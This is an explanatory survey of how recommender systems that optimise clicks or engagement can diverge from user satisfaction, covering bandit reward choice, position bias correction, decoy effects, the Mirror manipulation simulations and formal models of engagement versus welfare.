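Suppose a news site has two headlines for the same slot. Of the people who see headline A, 10% click, and the article satisfies 20% of those who click. Of the people who see headline B, 6% click, and the article satisfies 70% of those who click.

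| Per 100 displays | Headline A | Headline B |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 10 | 6 |
| Satisfied readers | 2 | 4.2 |
| Readers who clicked and were not satisfied | 8 | 1.8 |

A bandit rewarded for clicks will converge on A, and its regret per display will approach zero. More data would only strengthen the evidence that A gets more clicks. Over a million displays, a site that showed only A would have no regret in clicks but 22,000 fewer satisfied readers than a site that showed only B. While the bandit is still exploring, every 100 displays of B add 4 clicks to its regret, even though B satisfies more readers.

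If the site instead supplied a reward of 1 for each satisfied reader, the expected rewards would be 0.02 for A and 0.042 for B, and the same algorithm would converge on B. However, satisfaction is much harder to observe than clicks. If one reader in a hundred answered a survey, the site would need about a hundred times as many displays to collect the same number of reports as if everyone answered.

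Ranking by CTR can pick the better headline even when the more clickable one satisfies a smaller share of its readers. Article A is clicked by 10% of the people who see it, so if it satisfied more than 42% of those who clicked, it would exceed the 4.2% of viewers that B satisfies. CTR puts two headlines in the wrong order only when the less clickable one satisfies a large enough share of its readers to more than make up for getting fewer clicks. This comparison ignores disappointed readers, and A would still have more of them than B.

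### Rewards in working systems

Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026), in *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, found a similar reversal in a test of push notifications on a large online marketplace. They wanted a bandit to choose messages that led to conversions (valuable actions such as purchases or bookings). Conversions can take weeks, so the bandit learned from a signal available on the day of the message. Users who gave this signal were more likely to convert. But across the roughly five messages, the ones that scored best on the signal tended to have the lowest conversion rates, with a rank correlation of about −0.8.

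Both patterns can hold at once, because keen customers may respond quickly to any message, while a particular message may attract quick responses from people who will never buy. Lee and colleagues stress that the correlation is weak evidence because it is based on only five messages. In a later test, a one-day reward would again have favoured messages with mediocre or poor results over 25 days, but the messages differed so little that this ranking was uncertain too.

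At Target, a bandit chose and ordered 7 of 18 recommendation panels and received a reward of 1 for each click on a panel. In an A/B test lasting almost two weeks, it raised CTR on the website by 4.9% over a fixed order. Items added to carts per visitor rose by 1.5% and the order rate by 2.8%, though neither was part of the reward. Clicks were therefore a useful proxy for sales here, at least over two weeks, but the test did not measure whether customers were glad of what they bought. Rath and colleagues report that regret levelled off after three days, but they calculated it from predicted clicks, so it shows only that the bandit had settled on panels that people were likely to click.

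Companies can build goals other than clicks into the reward. *Hierarchical Contextual Uplift Bandits for Catalog Personalization* (2026) reports that in a 2025 experiment, the fantasy sports platform Dream11 gave revenue a weight of 1.0 and short-term engagement and retention 0.5 each. Spotify's home-page bandit receives a reward if the user streams anything on the page, which Feijer and colleagues acknowledge is a short-term measure. For podcasts, Spotify has also tested a bandit with a delayed, long-term reward, which can capture disappointment that appears only after the click. This system, described in *Impatient Bandits* (2025), uses Thompson sampling and learns from partial results while it waits for the final outcome. It did better in an A/B test than methods that ignored the partial results, and Spotify later rolled out a method based on it to all users.

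### Articles that lead to more reading

The standard bandit treats each visit as a separate event, so the reward for an article doesn't include anything the reader does next. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2016), in *Optimization in Online Content Recommendation Services*, studied the effect of including those later actions. They worked with Outbrain, which places links to further articles at the bottom of news pages. Between 15% and 30% of clicks on its recommendations came after a reader's first click, but its algorithms ranked each link by CTR alone.

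Besbes and colleagues estimated each article's clickability and engageability. Clickability is how likely readers are to click a link to the article, which depends mainly on the title. Engageability is how likely they are to click onwards once they are on its page. The researchers used 30 days of data from one media site and made separate estimates for every two hours because news goes stale. Across about 5,000 articles, the correlation between the two quantities was only 0.03, so knowing how well an article attracted clicks was almost no help in predicting whether readers would continue from it. The researchers call articles with high clickability and low engageability "traffic traps". A system that ranks by CTR keeps recommending them because people keep clicking on them.

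In their illustration, a reader will certainly click a month-old story about a starlet's arrest, find it stale and leave. The same reader has a 75% chance of clicking a new report on a Saturn mission, and will certainly click the starlet story after reading it. Ranking by CTR puts the starlet story first and yields one click. Putting the Saturn report first yields 0.75 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.5 expected clicks. This order still leads the reader to the stale story because the goal is still to collect clicks.

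For a live test, the researchers replaced CTR in one group of Outbrain's algorithms with the index

$$\text{CTR} \times (1 + \text{exit-CTR})$$

where exit-CTR is the share of an article's views after which the reader went on to view at least one more page. The test ran for 56 hours on one site in December 2013 and covered readers who had just clicked a recommendation. The new index produced 9.86% more clicks per visit, based on 13,155 visits with it and 58,116 without. The overall gain was statistically significant, but results for individual four-hour periods ranged from a 16.2% loss to a 35.8% gain.

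Headline A could still rank above headline B if the system looked one step ahead. Suppose every satisfied reader viewed another page and no dissatisfied reader did. A's index would be 0.10 × 1.2 = 0.12 and B's would be 0.06 × 1.7 = 0.102, so A would still come first. The index counts the first click in full whether or not the article was any good. Further reading is also an ambiguous sign, since some people open another article because the last one did not answer their question. However, Besbes and colleagues found a correlation of 0.28 between engageability and time spent on articles, which suggests that engageability captures some of an article's quality.

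### Users who are still learning what they like

Bandits usually assume that a user's response reflects an existing preference, but someone who has never watched a guitar lesson can't know how much they would enjoy one. *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2022) models a person who discovers their tastes by consuming. The system recommends one kind of item at a time, and the person accepts or rejects it. The person finds out how good the item is only by accepting it, and the system never receives that information.

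The modelled user keeps a range of plausible values for each kind of item and rejects a kind only when another is clearly better. Suppose Paul, after two videos of each kind, thinks lessons are worth between 3 and 9 to him and gossip between 2 and 8. The ranges overlap, so he accepts both. After fifty of each, the ranges might be 6 to 7 for lessons and 4 to 5 for gossip, and he starts to reject gossip. His early clicks on gossip therefore showed only that he hadn't ruled it out, and his later rejections are far more informative.

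Yao and colleagues designed an algorithm for such users. It first offers one kind of item until the user rejects it, then moves on to the next kind, and cycles through the kinds until the user has accepted enough items to have well-founded opinions. After that, it repeatedly offers the remaining kind that the user has accepted least often, dropping any kind the user rejects, until one is left.

This takes longer than learning from someone who reports how good each item was. If $\delta$ is the permitted probability of picking the wrong kind, the number of recommendations grows in proportion to $1/\delta$ instead of $\log(1/\delta)$. Cutting the permitted error from 1% to 0.1% takes about ten times as many recommendations rather than one and a half times as many. Yao and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid this growth in their setting. Learning is slower partly because an unlucky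 start can mislead the user as well as the system. If Paul's first few lessons happen to be bad, he may reject the next one and so not find out whether it was better.

In simulations with 20 kinds of item and a permitted error of 1%, the new algorithm found the best kind in every run, after about 4,000 recommendations on average. A leading standard method stopped after about 3,200 and found the best kind 94.7% of the time. Recommending all kinds equally often and choosing the one with the most acceptances found it only 47.6% of the time. *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (2022) extends the approach to users whose tastes depend on items' features. Its algorithm also infers nothing from users' choices until their own estimates are accurate enough.

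The simulated users followed the model's rule, and their underlying tastes never changed, so recommendations could only reveal tastes they already had. The model also assumes that people reject what they have learned is worse for them. It doesn't account for Paul, who clicks on another feud clip at eleven at night even though he knows from long experience how little he gets from them.

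## What a click records: attention, position and comparison

A bandit that shows Paul a guitar lesson and gets no click treats the display as evidence against the lesson. But Paul may never have looked that far down the screen. The examination model separates these two possibilities. It assumes that people click an item only if they notice it and then find it attractive, so the probability of a click on item $i$ at position $r$ is

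$$P(\text{click}) = p_r \times a_i$$

where $p_r$ is the probability that the person notices position $r$, and $a_i$ is the probability that they click item $i$ once they have noticed it. If Paul notices the eighth position 20% of the time and would click the lesson on half of those occasions, its click rate is 10%. A much less appealing video, which he would click one time in ten, gets the same click rate at the top of the screen if he always looks there.

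### Where people look and what they trust

In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), Joachims, Granka and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 29 students who used Google to answer ten questions. The students looked at the first and second results almost equally often but clicked the first far more.

The first result may simply have been better, so the researchers ran a second round with 22 students. Without telling the students, they swapped the top two results for some and reversed the whole page for others. Separate judges ranked the results by how promising they looked. On the swapped pages where the judges preferred the result now in first place, students clicked only that result 15 times and only the second result once. Where the judges preferred the result now in second place, students clicked only the first result 10 times and only the second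 7 times. So the students responded to quality, but they also trusted Google's order. The basic examination model leaves out this trust, because it assumes an item is equally attractive in every position once someone has noticed it.

Clicks also depended on the other results. When the page was in reverse order, students looked further down, and the average position of their clicks moved from 2.66 to 4.03. But they also clicked on results that the judges had ranked lower. Among clicks on the top five positions, the clicked results had an average judges' rank of 3.27, where 1 is best, compared with 2.67 on the other pages.

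Joachims and colleagues concluded that a click is poor evidence that a result is good, but fairly good evidence that it is better than the results the user skipped. When a student skipped one result and clicked another below it, the judges also preferred the clicked result 81% of the time in the first round. Two judges agreed 90% of the time. The order of a student's clicks was much less informative. The judges preferred the later of two clicked results 67% of the time in the first round and 47% in the second, when guessing would give 50%. These results don't support the rule in *IncVNM* that users click better items first, though students looking up facts may behave differently from shoppers.

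### Correcting for position

Inverse propensity weighting can correct for differences in attention by dividing each click by $p_r$, the probability that a person notices an item at position $r$. The average count per display is then $p_r a_i / p_r = a_i$, the item's attractiveness. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016) developed this approach for search engines in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*.

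Suppose Paul's app has shown the feud clip and the guitar lesson 1,000 times each, always in the same positions:

| Video | Position | Chance of being noticed | Clicks | Raw CTR | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feud clip | 1 | 100% | 100 | 10% | 10% |
| Guitar lesson | 8 | 20% | 40 | 4% | 20% |

The clip has the higher CTR, but people who notice the lesson are twice as likely to click it as people who notice the clip are to click the clip. In simulations by Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, a ranker that ignored position bias barely improved with more data, while one that corrected for it approached the performance of a ranker trained on full relevance judgements. With little data, a few heavily weighted clicks made the corrected ranker worse.

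The researchers estimated the chance of being noticed by running an experiment on a live search engine for scientific articles. For a week, they swapped the top result with one from a random position among the first 21. They then compared how often people clicked the same result at the top and lower down. The lowest estimate was about 12% of the rate at the top, so the correction counts a click at that position as about eight clicks at the top. They trained one ranker with the correction and one without it, then mixed the two rankers' results on the same page. Users clicked more of the corrected ranker's results on 95 queries and more of the other's on 60, with 102 ties.

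*Model-based Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2022) shows that the correction removes the bias only if these probabilities are right. If people actually notice the eighth position 50% of the time, the lesson's true rate is 8%, below the clip's 10%, and the correction has put the two videos in the wrong order. The same error occurs whenever the actual chance of noticing the lesson is above 40%. Joachims and colleagues found that, for rarely noticed positions, guessing too high is safer than guessing too low, because a low guess gives each click there too much weight.

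The estimates are harder to make from real logs. *Feature-Enhanced Network with Hybrid Debiasing Strategies for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2023) found that standard methods, applied to real search data, produced probabilities that did not fall steadily down the page. The researchers suspected that invalid clicks, malicious activity and differences in presentation had interfered, and instead used fixed weights based on the click rate at each position, rising from 1 at the top to 2.51 in tenth place. However, better results usually appear higher up, so click rates by position reflect both quality and attention.

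The method also requires every relevant item to have some chance of being noticed, so it cannot correct for a guitar lesson that the retrieval stage has filtered out.

Even with perfect probabilities, the correction recovers only how attractive an item is before someone opens it. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel prove that it can still find the best ranking when people sometimes click irrelevant results by mistake. But their proof assumes that people who see an irrelevant result are equally likely to click it whichever one it is, and less likely to click it than a relevant one. A misleading headline breaks this assumption because it attracts more mistaken clicks than other irrelevant results. Adjusting for position would not stop headline A from beating headline B in the bandit example.

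How much this matters depends on how well the preview represents the item. In the second round of the eye-tracking study, preferences inferred from skipped results matched the judges' view of the previews 83% of the time and their view of the full pages 78%. The difference was not statistically significant, so Google's previews seem to have represented the pages fairly accurately. But Google built part of each preview from the text of the page, whereas on a video app, the person who chooses the title and picture usually benefits from the click.

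### Displayed ratings as anchors

A platform could avoid relying on previews by asking people to rate items afterwards, but a recommender can influence these ratings too if it shows its own prediction first. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, ran three laboratory experiments. In two of them, participants rated television programmes immediately after watching them. The displayed ratings acted as anchors, pulling participants' own ratings towards them, and this pull increased linearly with how far the researchers moved the displayed rating. The effect also depended on how reliable people thought the system was, so seeing a number was only part of the cause.

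Suppose Paul would give a programme three stars if he saw no prediction, and each star above three in a displayed prediction raises his rating by 0.3. If the app predicts five stars, he gives 3.6. The app then records an error of 1.4 stars instead of 2, so its prediction looks more accurate than it was. The app also trains on the inflated rating. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* warns that such distorted ratings make later recommendations worse.

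Paul may have enjoyed the programme more because he expected to, or he may only have reported a higher number. Later experiments by Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, suggest that reporting explains part of the effect. Graphical displays distorted ratings less than numerical ones, though no design removed the distortion. One cause was that the display and the answer used compatible scales, which has little to do with how good the programme was.

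### Recommendations as information

A recommendation can also change someone's choice by telling them something useful. Films, books and lessons are experience goods, which people can judge fully only after trying them. In a model by Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar (2019), in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, the value of item $n$ to user $i$ is

$$x_{i,n} = v_{i,n} + \beta v_n$$

where $v_n$ is the part of the value that all users share, $v_{i,n}$ is the user's personal taste for the item, and $\beta$ sets how much the shared part matters. Users know neither part in advance, but each item they try tells them something about similar items. The recommender knows the shared part from other people's experience and passes it on.

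Without this help, users can get stuck. Suppose Paul expects a value of 0 from every video, then watches a gossip clip that turns out to be worth −0.5. In one of the model's examples, he would then expect −0.25 from similar clips and −0.125 from something quite different, such as a documentary. But he is less uncertain about the clips, which have a variance of 0.75 compared with 0.94 for the documentary. The model's users subtract $\gamma/2$ times the variance from the value they expect, where $\gamma$ measures their dislike of risk. With $\gamma = 2$, the clip scores −1.00 and the documentary −1.06, so Paul picks another clip even though he expects it to be worse.

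Aridor and colleagues simulated users who each chose 20 items out of 200. On average, recommendations led users to items they valued more, and to a wider range of items. The gain was smaller when similar items had similar values, because users then learned more from their own choices. Recommendations also made different users' choices more alike, since everyone received the same information about the part of an item's value that users share. The model fits a 2014 report by Nguyen and colleagues that people's film choices narrowed over time even without recommendations, and that recommendations could counteract this.

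The recommender in this model has exact information about the shared value and reports it accurately, which we can't assume of a system trained on clicks. Still, the model shows why a change in Paul's choices alone does not prove that a recommender has misled him.

### The decoy effect

In other cases, the display changes people's choices without telling them anything new about the options they were considering. One example is what psychologists call the decoy effect. When people are choosing between a cheap, slow bus and an expensive, fast taxi, adding a second bus that is slower and more expensive than the first can make the first bus look better, even though hardly anyone wants the second.

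Zhu and colleagues built this effect into the first test of Mirror, their framework for studying whether recommenders gain clicks by exploiting bounded rationality. Their example gives each option a travel time $h$ and a price $m$, with lower numbers being better. The bus, which they label d1, has a time of 0.8 and a price of 0.2. The second bus, d2, has 1.0 and 0.4, and the taxi, d3, has 0.1 and 0.8. People feel regret whenever another option is faster or cheaper:

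$$R_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \big[\max(h_i - h_j, 0) + \max(m_i - m_j, 0)\big]$$

The probability of choosing option $i$ is then

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{-R_i}}{e^{-1} + \sum_j e^{-R_j}}$$

where $e^{-1}$ represents choosing nothing, and both sums cover only the options that the person notices.

Suppose everyone notices every option. With only the bus and the taxi on offer, the regret for the bus is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, because the taxi is faster. The regret for the taxi is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, because the bus is cheaper. Adding a second bus that is slower and more expensive than the first leaves the regret for the first bus at 0.7. But the second bus is still cheaper than the taxi by 0.4, so the regret for the taxi rises to 1.0.

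| Choice | Without the second bus | With the second bus |
|---|---|---|
| Bus (d1) | 35% | 33% |
| Taxi (d3) | 39% | 24% |
| Second bus (d2) | – | 18% |
| Nothing | 26% | 24% |

Adding the second bus put the first bus ahead of the taxi, which had been leading. Both lost choices, but the taxi lost far more. If each option had a fixed appeal, the second bus would have taken the same proportion of choices from both, and the taxi would have stayed ahead. The original preference for the taxi was slight, however. When each option appears alone, the model's users choose the taxi 52.5% of the time and the bus 50%.

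A ranker can exploit the effect by controlling which options people are likely to compare. Zhu and colleagues assume that users always notice the first position, notice the second 80% of the time and the third 60% of the time. With the taxi first and the two buses after it, their formulas give a 73% chance of a click, and the taxi gets 46% of the clicks. With the two buses first and the taxi last, the chance of a click rises to 75%, but the taxi's share falls to 22%. Part of that fall is ordinary position bias, because users are least likely to notice the last position.

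Zhu and colleagues trained two models on this kind of data. DeepFM scores each item separately, while SetRank is a re-ranker that takes the whole slate as input. When all the training data came from a ranker that used the decoy, SetRank got more clicks than DeepFM, but a smaller share of its clicks went to the user's favourite.

### The Mirror simulation

Mirror applies the same approach to more realistic simulated users. It first shows each user every item alone and records the probability of a click, which it treats as the user's initial preference. The items with the highest probabilities are the user's favourites. Rankers with known strategies then collect training data, the models learn from it, and each model ranks items for the same users. Mirror then measures CTR and the share of clicks that went to the initial favourites.

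In one experiment, the simulated users came from a neural network trained to imitate the clicks in a log of real web searches. The researchers used 35,000 queries with ten documents each. For every page, the system picked five of the ten documents at random, so the rankers controlled only their order. An unbiased ranker sorted the documents by initial preference. A click-greedy ranker had access to the simulated user and chose whichever of the 120 possible orders would produce the most clicks. Three models trained on an equal mixture of data from these two rankers:

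| Ranker | CTR | Share of clicks on initial favourites | Manipulation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 0.196 | 0.838 | 1.000 |
| DeepFM | 0.201 | 0.747 | 1.122 |
| LambdaFM | 0.201 | 0.719 | 1.154 |
| SetRank | 0.203 | 0.729 | 1.138 |
| Click-greedy | 0.232 | 0.550 | 1.384 |

The click-greedy ranker got 18% more clicks than the unbiased one, but fewer clicks on favourites. Multiplying the two middle columns gives a rough count per 100 documents shown. Clicks on favourites fell from about 16 to 13, while clicks on other documents rose from about 3 to 10.

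The extra clicks must come partly from the way one document affects clicks on another, because position bias alone cannot explain them. In the basic examination model, the order that gets the most clicks puts the most attractive document in the most noticed position, and so on down the page, which is also the unbiased order. In one case that Zhu and colleagues examined, the simulated user was more interested in a pair of documents when the middling one came before the favourite than when the favourite came first. They compare this to the decoy effect.

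Another possible explanation comes from web search, where someone who finds the answer in the first document has no reason to open the rest. Putting a weaker document first could therefore produce more clicks by making the search take longer. In that case the extra clicks would reflect wasted effort rather than a change in preferences. Under either explanation, a higher CTR would not mean that users were better off.

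The trained models were much less extreme than the click-greedy ranker. They got only 2% to 4% more clicks than the unbiased ranker, though the share of clicks on favourites fell by 9 to 12 percentage points. They also differed little from each other. SetRank's CTR was about 1% higher than DeepFM's, and that share was less than 2 points lower.

The manipulation scores do not fit neatly with the study's conclusion that re-rankers manipulate users more. LambdaFM scores each document separately, as DeepFM does, yet it has a higher manipulation score than SetRank. This happens because of how Mirror calculates the score:

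$$\exp\left(\max\left\{\frac{F_U - F_D}{F_U + F_D}, 0\right\} + \max\left\{\frac{C_D - C_U}{C_D + C_U}, 0\right\}\right)$$

Here $F$ is the favourites' share of clicks, $C$ is the CTR, $D$ is the order under test and $U$ is the unbiased order. Because the formula adds the two terms, a ranker that orders documents badly can get a high score without gaining any clicks. But Zhu and colleagues define manipulation as requiring both a benefit to the platform and a change in the user's preferences, and they acknowledge that LambdaFM's neglect of favourites was not effective manipulation.

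Zhu and colleagues' argument that SetRank manipulates more than DeepFM has a similar weakness. After training on purely click-greedy data, SetRank put the user's favourite and least favourite items both at an average position of 3.00, while DeepFM put them at 2.56 and 3.47. But a random order would also give averages of 3 in a slate of five. SetRank seems to have stopped favouring the items users initially liked, rather than systematically pushing them down.

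No real person saw any of these rankings, so Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that recommenders can manipulate real users rests on simulated clicks. They chose a network trained on real clicks because it had performed better than other click models on unfamiliar lists. But the click-greedy ranker searches for the order that gets the most simulated clicks, so it exploits the network's errors as well as any human weaknesses the network has learned. Its 18% gain could therefore be larger than it would be with real people.

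### Repeated recommendations

Two further experiments let the simulated users change over time. Mirror measures the change by comparing a user's ranked list of favourites before and after the recommendations. A preference shift of 0 means the lists are identical, and 1 means they have nothing in common.

The first experiment used invented users who saw one document at a time for up to 20 rounds. Each user had a limited time budget, and high-quality documents used up less of it, so users who saw them stayed longer. A planning ranker chose topics to maximise total clicks over all the rounds. The researchers trained two models on data from the planning ranker and an unbiased ranker, in equal parts. One of them also used the documents that the user had clicked so far:

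| Ranker | CTR | Share of clicks on initial favourites | Preference shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 0.363 | 0.669 | 0.002 |
| Model without recent clicks | 0.373 | 0.528 | 0.007 |
| Model with recent clicks | 0.383 | 0.320 | 0.014 |
| Planning | 0.386 | 0.280 | 0.020 |

The planning ranker got fewer clicks than the unbiased one in each of the first nine rounds and more from the tenth on, when more of its users were still there. It kept them by moving them towards topics with higher-quality documents. Mirror counts this as manipulation, but many users would welcome the change if "quality" meant that the documents were better. In this simulation it means only that a document uses up less of the time budget, so the results cannot show whether users benefited.

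The second experiment used a network trained on logs from NetEase, a Chinese games company. An unbiased ranker had a CTR of 0.438, and almost all the clicks went to initial favourites. A reinforcement learning system, which learned by trial and error to maximise clicks, raised CTR to 0.552 but lowered the favourites' share of clicks to 0.568. The researchers then trained three kinds of model on that system's data, with and without updates from users' latest clicks. The updates raised CTR and lowered the favourites' share for all three. The largest change was in BERT4Rec, whose CTR rose from 0.457 to 0.495 while the favourites' share fell from 0.695 to 0.611. When most of the training data came from the unbiased ranker, the pattern reversed, and the models without updates were more manipulative.

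The updates raised preference shift by only about 0.01 for each model. Even the unbiased ranker produced a shift of 0.650, compared with 0.774 for the reinforcement learning system. Most of the change in these users' favourites therefore happened without any attempt to maximise clicks. Only evidence from real users can show whether their tastes change in the same way.

All of these measures treat the user's initial preference as the standard, but that preference is a click probability. In the web-search experiment, the network reads each page from top to bottom, so showing a document alone is the same as putting it first. This removes the effects of position and comparison, but a misleading title can still make a document a "favourite". Mirror would also penalise a recommender if its users learned about something better, as they do in Aridor and colleagues' model. If Paul's app kept ranking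 feud clips first because he was most likely to click them in January, it would get the lowest possible manipulation score, even if he would have preferred guitar lessons once he had tried a few.

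## When more engagement means less welfare: formal models

Unlike Mirror, some models specify how much users benefit separately from what they do, so we can calculate when one rises while the other falls. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model a platform that wants its users to be happy but can observe only their behaviour, and takes longer visits as a sign of happier users.

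They compare this platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest eats those too, then goes home wishing there had been fewer. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been good for the guest.

### Two selves and one feed

The model divides a person into an impulsive self, System 1, and a reflective self, System 2. Kleinberg and colleagues treat what the reflective self wants as the person's actual preferences. Suppose Paul is watching a feed of videos, one after another. Four quantities determine how his evening goes:

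- $v$ is the average value of a video to his reflective self while it is still interested.
- $W$ is the value of what he could do elsewhere in the time that one video takes.
- $q$ is the chance, after each video, that his reflective self still wants more.
- $p$ is the chance that a video appeals to his impulsive self, which carries him on to the next one before he has considered leaving. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the "moreishness" of the content.

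A visit has two phases. The first lasts until Paul's reflective self has had enough. On average he watches $1 + q + q^2 + \dots = 1/(1-q)$ videos in this phase and gains $v - W$ from each. Impulse makes no difference in this phase, because both selves want to keep watching.

In the second phase, Paul would like to stop, but he can leave only when a video fails to appeal to his impulsive self. He watches another $p + p^2 + \dots = p/(1-p)$ videos on average. Each gives him nothing and costs him $W$. His expected utility $S$ (his total gain from the visit) and the expected number of videos $T$ are therefore

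$$\mathbb{E}[S] = \max\left(\frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p},\ 0\right), \qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Utility can't fall below zero because the reflective self also decides whether to open the app. It foresees both phases and stays away if the visit would leave Paul worse off, in which case $T$ is zero too.

Take $v = 1.5$, $W = 1$ and $q = 0.9$. In the first phase, Paul watches 10 videos and gains 0.5 from each, or 5 in total. The table shows what happens as the platform makes its videos more moreish, first without making them any better and then with $v$ rising alongside $p$:

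| Chance of impulse, $p$ | Videos per visit | Utility if $v$ stays at 1.5 | Utility if $v = 1.5 + p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 | 9 |
| 5/6 | 15 | 0 | 8.3 |
| 0.9 | 19 | Paul has quit | 5 |

If $v$ stays at 1.5, every increase in $p$ up to 5/6 lengthens the visit and makes Paul worse off. A platform that raised $p$ in small steps, keeping each change that lengthened visits, would end up at 15 videos per visit, where Paul gains nothing on balance. After one more increase he would stop opening the app, so the platform's experiments would show steady gains and then a sudden collapse. Kleinberg and colleagues liken this to people who use an app heavily and then announce that they are deleting their account.

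In the last column, the videos become both better and harder to leave, like guitar lessons from a teacher who is also funny. Paul's utility rises to a peak of 9.7 when $p$ is about 0.68. Up to that point, a platform that maximises engagement helps him, even though he watches about two more videos than he meant to. Beyond it, his utility falls, reaching zero when $p$ is about 0.93 and visits average 24 videos.

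### Why session length cannot tell the cases apart

The platform can see only the second column of the table, and its first four entries are the same whether Paul's utility is falling to 0 or rising to 9. The formula for session length does not include $v$, the value of each video. If $p$ were 0 and $v$ rose from 1.5 to 2, Paul's utility would double to 10, but he would still watch 10 videos.

Session length depends on $p$ and $q$, but swapping their values leaves it unchanged. For example, two apps might both have $v = 3$ and $W = 1$, with $q = 0.9$ and $p = 0.8$ in the first and $q = 0.8$ and $p = 0.9$ in the second. Visits to both average 14 videos, and the full distribution of session lengths is the same, so nobody could tell the apps apart from session lengths alone. Yet a visit to the first app is worth 16 to the user, while a visit to the second is worth 1.

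Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when maximising engagement lowers users' utility, the content it selects is more moreish than the best available content, or holds people's interest for longer while giving them less value per item, or both. The second can happen even to someone with no impulsive self. Suppose $p = 0$ and a series of guitar lessons has $v = 3$ and $q = 0.8$. Paul watches 5 lessons and gains 10. If the teacher pads the series so that $v = 1.5$ and $q = 0.9$, he watches 10 lessons and gains 5.

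Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that engagement is a good guide when none of the content is very moreish and all of it has similar value. Suppose $p$ never exceeds 0.1, $v$ is always within 0.05 of 1.5, and the best content keeps people for 10 videos. Maximising engagement then leaves a user's utility at most about 1.2 below the maximum possible. They suggest that the most viewed calculus tutorial might be the best one, but that this might not hold for clickbait.

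### What a platform could measure instead

A platform could use surveys to find out which case it is in, even if it gets too few answers to judge every change by them. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how worthwhile a visit was and comparing their answers with its length. If the answers measure utility accurately, this comparison distinguishes the two apps, which session length alone could not do. Visits of 9, 20 and 30 videos have average utilities of 8, 22 and 39 in the first app, and 4, 1 and −6 in the second. Very long visits mostly come from lasting interest in the first app and from impulse in the second.

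A platform could also ask people how long they had wanted to stay. In the example with $p = 0.8$, Paul wanted to watch 10 videos and watched 14. The four extra videos are a measure of moreishness, but reducing that number to zero would be a poor goal, because someone who never opens the app also has no unwanted viewing. In the last column of the table, Paul is best off with some unwanted viewing.

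The number of users is also informative, because people differ in what else they could be doing. With $v = 1.5$ and $q = 0.9$, an app with $p = 0$ is worth opening for anyone whose $W$ is below 1.5, but at $p = 0.8$, $W$ must be below about 1.07. As $p$ rises, the people with the best alternatives leave first, and visits by those who remain get longer. This would look like an improvement in an A/B test that reported only the average session length of active users.

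Design changes can also help identify moreish content. Autoplay raises $p$ because the next video starts without a decision. If turning it on increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. Kleinberg and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about content that people mostly watch through clips embedded elsewhere, since those viewers never decided to open the app. These inferences are reliable only if the designers are right about how each feature affects $p$, $q$ and $v$.

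The best video on a longer menu is likely to be better, but a longer menu is also more likely to include a thumbnail that triggers an impulse. If each thumbnail has a 10% chance of triggering one, at least one will do so in 65% of ten-video menus. Maximising engagement therefore tends to produce longer menus than are best for users. Kleinberg and colleagues constructed an exception, in which a longer menu made the reflective self choosier, so people watched less and were better off.

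### Breaks that backfire

Reminders to take a break give the reflective self a chance to leave. Suppose one item in ten is a reminder that takes as long as a video, has no value, never triggers an impulse and doesn't reduce Paul's interest in what follows. If $v = 1.5$ and $p = 5/6$, the reminders raise his utility from 0 to 0.9. If $p = 0$, they lower it from 5 to 3.9, because they take up time and there is no impulse to interrupt.

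One of China's largest short-video platforms tried something similar in the spring of 2022. For a week, it gave a ranking boost between 1 and 5 a.m. to videos in which 28 celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, compared users the platform randomly assigned to the boost with users who had the normal ranking. The campaign increased late-night use by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and overall use stayed higher for weeks afterwards.

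The boost stopped for each user once a reminder had appeared in their feed, so repeated showings of the same clips cannot explain the lasting effect. The reminders to take a break were celebrity clips. Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content to detect their interest in it. On this account, those users' responses to the reminders supplied the missing data, and the recommender then showed them more celebrity content.

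Luo and colleagues describe this as the system correcting a mistake about users' preferences. That may be true of what people will watch. But the campaign's purpose was to get people to bed, and use would also have risen if the recommender had found something they struggle to stop watching at three in the morning.

### Popular videos and niche ones

Engagement can also mislead a platform whose users have perfect self-control. Suppose an app shows two videos at a time, and each user watches the one they value more, unless they have something better to do elsewhere. A popular video is worth 1 more than the alternative to anyone who watches it. Users watch a popular video on 80% of visits when the app shows two of them, and on 75% when it shows only one.

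The app also has videos about making lutes. One user in ten values these at 10 each and always watches them, while the other nine never do. If a hundred users visit once each, the totals are:

| What the app shows | Views | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| Two popular videos to everyone | 80 | 80 |
| One popular video and one lute video to everyone | 77.5 | 167.5 |
| Lute videos to the enthusiasts, two popular videos to the rest | 82 | 172 |

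An app that doesn't know who the lute enthusiasts are gets the most views from its next hundred visits by showing everyone two popular videos. Users then get less than half the available value, because the app counts a view worth 10 the same as a view worth 1. This happens even though nobody behaves impulsively or regrets a choice, and the lute enthusiasts watch something they mildly like.

The remedy is to start with a mixed screen. Enthusiasts identify themselves by watching the lute video, and the app can then give each group what it prefers. The test loses only 2.5 views per hundred users because everyone else still has a popular video to watch. Better matching then adds 2 views in every later round of visits, so the app recovers its losses by the second of those rounds. A platform that looks far enough ahead therefore has a reason to explore even if it cares only about engagement.

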